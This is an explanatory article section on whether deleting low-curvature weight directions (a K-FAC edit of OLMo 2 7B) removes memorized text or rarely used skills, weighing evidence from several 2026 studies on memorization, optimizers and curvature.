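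Measurements by Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026), in *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature*, suggest that flat directions contain something useful. They divided Muon's steps into bands, from the largest singular values of the accumulated gradient to the smallest. Partway through training, the top band had 29 times the curvature of the next, but its gradient signal was only nine times as strong. Shifting the steps away from the largest singular values late in training slightly lowered the final loss. However, these directions come from the gradient, not from the finished weights that the K-FAC edit changes.

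Muon's advantage with rare facts may come with a tendency to memorize by rote. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) trained models on text that included scrambled sequences, which a model can learn only by memorizing. Models trained with Muon began to memorize the scrambled text much earlier than those trained with Adam or ordinary gradient descent. One would expect this if rare facts and recited passages use the same kind of weight direction, one that matters to very few examples.

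Training the same model with Adam and with Muon, then applying the SVD and K-FAC edits to each version, could separate the effects of size and frequency. Wang and colleagues found that Muon makes the singular values of the weights more even, so the SVD edit should no longer remove rare facts first. The K-FAC edit still should, because a fact that rarely occurs adds little to the average curvature whichever optimizer is used.

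## Does curvature separate memory from reasoning, or rare use from common use?

Deleting low-curvature directions from OLMo 2 7B stops most recitation and damages arithmetic and factual recall, but does little harm to logic or to answering questions from a supplied text. This pattern has two possible explanations.

The memory account, which the title of Merullo and colleagues' paper suggests, is that curvature orders skills by how much they depend on stored material. On this account, recitation relies entirely on stored material, so it is at the flat end. Recalling a fact or adding two numbers mixes storage with computation, and logic needs almost no storage. The edit's effects roughly follow this order. Merullo and colleagues report that the edited model kept 3–16% of its original score on memorized text, 66–74% on mathematics, 74–86% on closed-book questions, 93–99% on open-book questions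 and 95–106% on logic.

The other explanation is the frequency account. Curvature averaged over a text sample measures how often and how strongly the model uses a direction on that text. Most memorized passages are rare, so their directions are flat, but the directions for anything else rare, including a general rule, should also be flat. Goodfire's explainer comes close to this view, linking low curvature to memorized content and "other rarely-used patterns".

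The two accounts make the same prediction for most of what a language model does, and differ in two cases.

| What the model has learned | Memory account | Frequency account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passage with few copies in the training data | Lost | Lost |
| A passage with a great many copies | Lost | Kept |
| A general skill that most text requires | Kept | Kept |
| A general skill that little text requires | Kept | Lost |

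We can't tell from the order in which benchmarks lose performance whether curvature separates memory from reasoning or rare use from common use, partly because some tests are stricter than others. A recited passage has to match for 48 tokens in a row. If each token had an independent 93% chance of still matching after the edit, only about 3% of passages would match completely.

### How strongly four tasks use the flat directions

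Merullo and colleagues also measured how much the unedited model uses the flat directions on different tasks. They ran it on four tasks and recorded the activations in layers 23 to 25, which the edit changes. For both the steepest 10% of directions and the flattest 50%, they divided the activation on memorized text by the activation on each task, then did the same for ordinary text.

The difference between the two bands' ratios matters more than either ratio alone, because a task might produce larger activations everywhere. Suppose ordinary text activates the steep band 1.2 times as strongly as a task does, but the flat band only 0.9 times as strongly. Like memorized text, the task then relies relatively more on flat directions than ordinary text does.

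SimpleMath (two-digit sums) and TriviaQA both showed this pattern. Boolean expressions and OpenBookQA with a supporting fact looked more like ordinary text and activated the flat band less strongly than memorized text did. The edit damaged the first two tasks and spared the other two, so the ratios sorted the tasks correctly. Merullo and colleagues describe the match as very close, but with only four tasks, picking two at random would give the same split one time in six.

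Both accounts also predict this result. The ratios suggest that the edit does more harm to tasks that rely on the deleted directions, but they don't show what those directions contain. The SimpleMath prompts consist of sums with five worked examples and no other text. Such prompts are unusual whether the model calculates the answers or looks them up.

The survival of Boolean expressions is better evidence for the memory account. Strings such as "not ( True ) and False" must be rare in web text, yet the model still handles them. The frequency account could still explain this if the model constantly uses the same mechanism to process common words like "not" and "or". Testing that explanation requires an independent measure of how often the model uses a mechanism. Without one, someone could explain any surviving skill by assuming that its mechanism is in common use.

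Merullo and colleagues also tested the model on Boar Etruscan, an invented language similar to pig Latin. The prompt gives the rules, so the model can't rely on having seen the language before. Their benchmark tables don't list a score for it, but if it is among the logic tasks, the edited model kept at least 95% of its original score. That would also favor the memory account, although applying a rule from the prompt may depend largely on the attention layers, which the edit doesn't change.

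CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fits the frequency account better. The model has to answer from what it learned in training, yet its score falls only from 75.1% to 73.1%. Everyday knowledge, like the elementary science in OpenBookQA, is stored but also commonly used. The multiple-choice format may have helped keep the score up here too.

### Do famous passages survive?

If frequency protects text, the edited model should still recite passages that appear very often in the training data. It still recites the preamble to the US Constitution and "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", but it no longer recites the *Macbeth* chant correctly. It also fails on "Lorem Ipsum", the name of the dummy text designers use to fill a page. The unedited model continues those two words with a stock description found on many websites, while the edited model writes something vague about the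 parts of a title.

Exact match can be a misleading test of forgetting. When completing a Bible verse about a wedding feast, the unedited model uses the King James wording, in which the wedding "was furnished with guests". The edited model writes that "the wedding hall was filled with guests", which is the wording of the New International Version. Exact match counts this as forgetting, but the model may be reciting another translation.

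The test scores don't show that fame protects a passage either. The edited model completes 3.4% of the memorized web passages, which are tested over 48 tokens, and 16.1% of the famous quotations, which are tested over only eight. If the model were equally likely to get each token right, it would match about 57% of the web passages for the first eight tokens. The true figure is probably lower, since completions that go wrong tend to do so early. Per token, the edit may have damaged recall of the quotations more than recall of the web text.

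This comparison is rough, because a quotation can have a prefix of a few words, while each web passage has a prefix of 64 tokens. The web passages may not be rare either, since the printed samples include comment-form instructions, lists of HTML tags and a notice about upgrading Flash, all of which presumably appear on thousands of pages. The published results therefore don't compare famous text with obscure text, and they can't show whether having many copies protects a passage.

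Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence from another family of models, Pythia, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They compared memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the training data with ones that occur five times or fewer. At each saved stage of training, they simulated a training step and calculated the cosine between the resulting change in the weights and the change that would improve the model's prediction of a sequence. A positive cosine means the step strengthens the memory, a negative one means it weakens the memory, and zero means it does neither.

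For the frequently repeated sequences, the effect of other training text turned negative early and kept getting worse. Other text was constantly overwriting these memories, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. For the rare sequences, the effect stayed around zero, so the model could keep them after seeing them only a few times.

This fits the frequency account. A direction that other text hardly affects will probably be flat on average, so the edit should remove rare memories first. Frequently repeated passages overlap more with directions that other text uses, which partly protects them from the edit. The evidence is limited because Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 sequences in each group and had to approximate the optimizer's updates. An average can also be near zero because positive and negative effects cancel, which can't happen with K-FAC's curvature.

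Another of their results favors the memory account. In models with up to a billion weights, disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) stopped recitation. If many unrelated passages depend on the same head, recitation has some mechanism of its own and isn't just an effect of the text being rare. But this mechanism is in the attention layers, so it can't explain what the K-FAC edit removes from the MLP blocks.

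### Rules that are rare but general

The clearest way to tell the two accounts apart is to find a general skill that the model seldom uses. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) created two such skills by mixing invented tasks into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights.

Each example in their tasks consisted of two tokens from a set of 100, followed by an answer. In one task, the model had to compare the tokens' positions in a hidden order. The other was modular addition, with each token standing for a number. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs out of training, so a model that had only memorized its examples would fail on those pairs. They also varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples in every training batch to one example every ten batches.

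Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. They also answered unseen pairs correctly, so they had learned a rule, although for the addition task this happened only at the higher frequencies. A general rule can therefore be rare in the training data.

To explain why size matters, Huang and colleagues analyzed a simpler linear model that learns several tasks at once. Each task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has features of different strengths $\lambda_{k,j}$. The usefulness of a feature is

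$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

or how often the task appears times how much the feature matters to it. They prove that the best model with room for $N$ features learns the $N$ most useful ones.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. If a feature's usefulness is its strength times its task's frequency, the common task's first five features score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature scores 0.05. A model with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, but with room for a fifth it learns the rare task's main feature.

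In this linear model, keeping only the four most useful features of a larger model leaves exactly what a four-feature model would have learned. The K-FAC edit also ranks directions by an average over the data, so it may make a large model behave like a smaller one and lose rare skills first, whether or not they are general. This is only an analogy, but comparing the edited 7B model with the unedited 1B model would be an easy test, since their perplexities are close (22.84 and 23.19). If the analogy holds, the two should do well and badly on similar tasks.

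The larger models also kept rare skills for the same reason that Pythia kept rare passages. In small models, updates from ordinary text undid what the model had learned from earlier examples of the comparison task before it saw more. Huang and colleagues measured this interference in neurons in the first MLP block that were important for the task. The gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine with the task's gradient of 0.10 in the 20-million-weight model and almost exactly zero in the billion-weight model.

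Ordinary text therefore has little effect on either a rare general rule or a rare memorized passage. This is the strongest evidence for the frequency account, because it suggests that curvature averaged over ordinary text can't distinguish them. But neither group of researchers measured K-FAC curvature or applied the edit, and the neurons are at the beginning of the model, whereas the edit changes later layers. Huang and colleagues also tested only two invented tasks, on models of at most 4 billion weights.

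Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that uncommon directions may hold "precise and sophisticated structure", such as the circular representation of numbers, and need not contain memorized or narrowly useful patterns. Their abstract is also more cautious than their title. In it, they propose that arithmetic and fact retrieval rely on specialized directions, whether or not the model has memorized the individual problems and facts.

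### How the text sample changes the ranking

If flatness reflects rare use, it should depend on the text used to measure curvature. The image experiments by Bernstein and colleagues and by Haink suggest this kind of dependence, since memorization no longer stood out as flat when the sample used to measure curvature contained many memorized images.

To see how the sample could affect arithmetic, suppose a model has ten directions for prose and ten for arithmetic. Each has a curvature of 1 on its own kind of text and 0 on the other. The edit keeps the directions with the highest curvature, taking just enough of them to reach 60% of the total curvature.

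| Share of arithmetic in the sample | Curvature of each prose direction | Curvature of each arithmetic direction | What the edit keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 7 prose directions |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any 12 directions |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 9 arithmetic directions |

Every row uses the same model weights. When arithmetic makes up 1% of the sample, the edit removes all the arithmetic directions, but at 70% it removes all the prose directions. Using mathematics-heavy text should therefore protect arithmetic, but the edit would remove something else instead, because it always keeps the same share of the total.

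K-FAC's error for rarely used directions makes the ranking even more sensitive to the text sample. If a direction is active only during calculations, K-FAC's estimate of its curvature grows with the square of the share of the text that contains calculations. Ten times as much arithmetic would raise the true curvature tenfold and K-FAC's estimate a hundredfold, so even a modest amount of extra mathematics might noticeably change the ranking.

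Merullo and colleagues don't report an edit based on mathematics-heavy text. Part of their sample comes from Dolmino, the mixture used in the last stage of OLMo 2's training, so it may already contain some mathematics, but they don't say how much. Measuring curvature separately for each kind of data is practical, at least for image models. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports that K-FAC estimates for eight vision tasks took four minutes in total, with 128 examples per task.

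In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) studied how the loss curvature of OLMo 2 7B itself depends on the data. They calculated a training step from a mixture of web text and mathematics, then measured how far the weights could move in that direction before the loss on other data began to rise. Their measure of sharpness is $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is this distance.

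When the step came mostly from mathematics, sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other kinds of data. When it came almost entirely from web text, sharpness rose for mathematics and for MMLU, an exam similar to MMLU-Pro. The measurements crossed at about 70% web text. So the same change to the weights can be safe for one kind of text and harmful for another.

But this doesn't show directly that the curvature changes. For a small step, the distance $\eta_c$ depends on the curvature and on how steeply the loss falls at the start. If the curvature along a step is 1, an initial slope of 0.1 gives a sharpness of 10, while a slope of 0.01 gives 100. Web text may have looked sharp simply because steps based on mathematics did little to reduce the loss on it. Kalra and colleagues also measured single training steps, not K-FAC directions, and they deleted nothing.

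The mixture may also affect the curvature of newly learned material. In *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M on narrow data, then trained it on ordinary text again. The more concentrated the narrow data had been, the more curvature contributed to the change in loss on that data during the later training. So the flatness of a direction may depend on how the model was trained as well as on the sample used to measure it.

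### Could the edit produce a "cognitive core"?

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, has proposed removing some of the knowledge in language models and keeping what he calls the "cognitive core". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Goodfire quotes in its explainer, he said that AI agents do poorly at things unlike what is on the internet and might do better with less knowledge or memory.

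The K-FAC edit offers some support for this idea. The edited model loses facts but can still reason logically and find answers in a supplied text, so a system built on it could look facts up.

The edit has not clearly made a language model better at anything. Its small gains on logic could be due to chance, and the vision transformer probably improved because it had memorized false labels that the edit could remove. None of the published tests measures how an edited model performs as an agent, so Karpathy's main claim remains untested. Goodfire also leaves open where advanced mathematics would fall on the curvature spectrum in more capable models.

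If the frequency account is right, the edit may work against Karpathy's goal. He wants agents to cope with unfamiliar situations, which probably require skills rarely needed for ordinary text. A method that deletes whatever is rarely used would remove some of those skills along with the trivia. Arithmetic may be an example, since most people would expect a cognitive core to add numbers correctly.

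Preventing memorization during training may not work either. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia-1B could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in its memorized sequences after 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps. Its score on a grammar test first leveled off around the same time, so stopping training before the model memorized much would also have kept it from learning basic grammar. Huang and colleagues argue that memorization can help a model learn general rules, because the model has to remember rare examples long enough to combine them.

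Merullo and colleagues suggest studying whether smaller models could specialize in reasoning. A small model trained on ordinary text would probably lose rare skills first, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But they point out that showing a model more examples of a task may be more efficient than making the model larger. Developers who want a small reasoning model may therefore do better by choosing which skills appear often in the training data than by deleting flat directions from a large model afterward.
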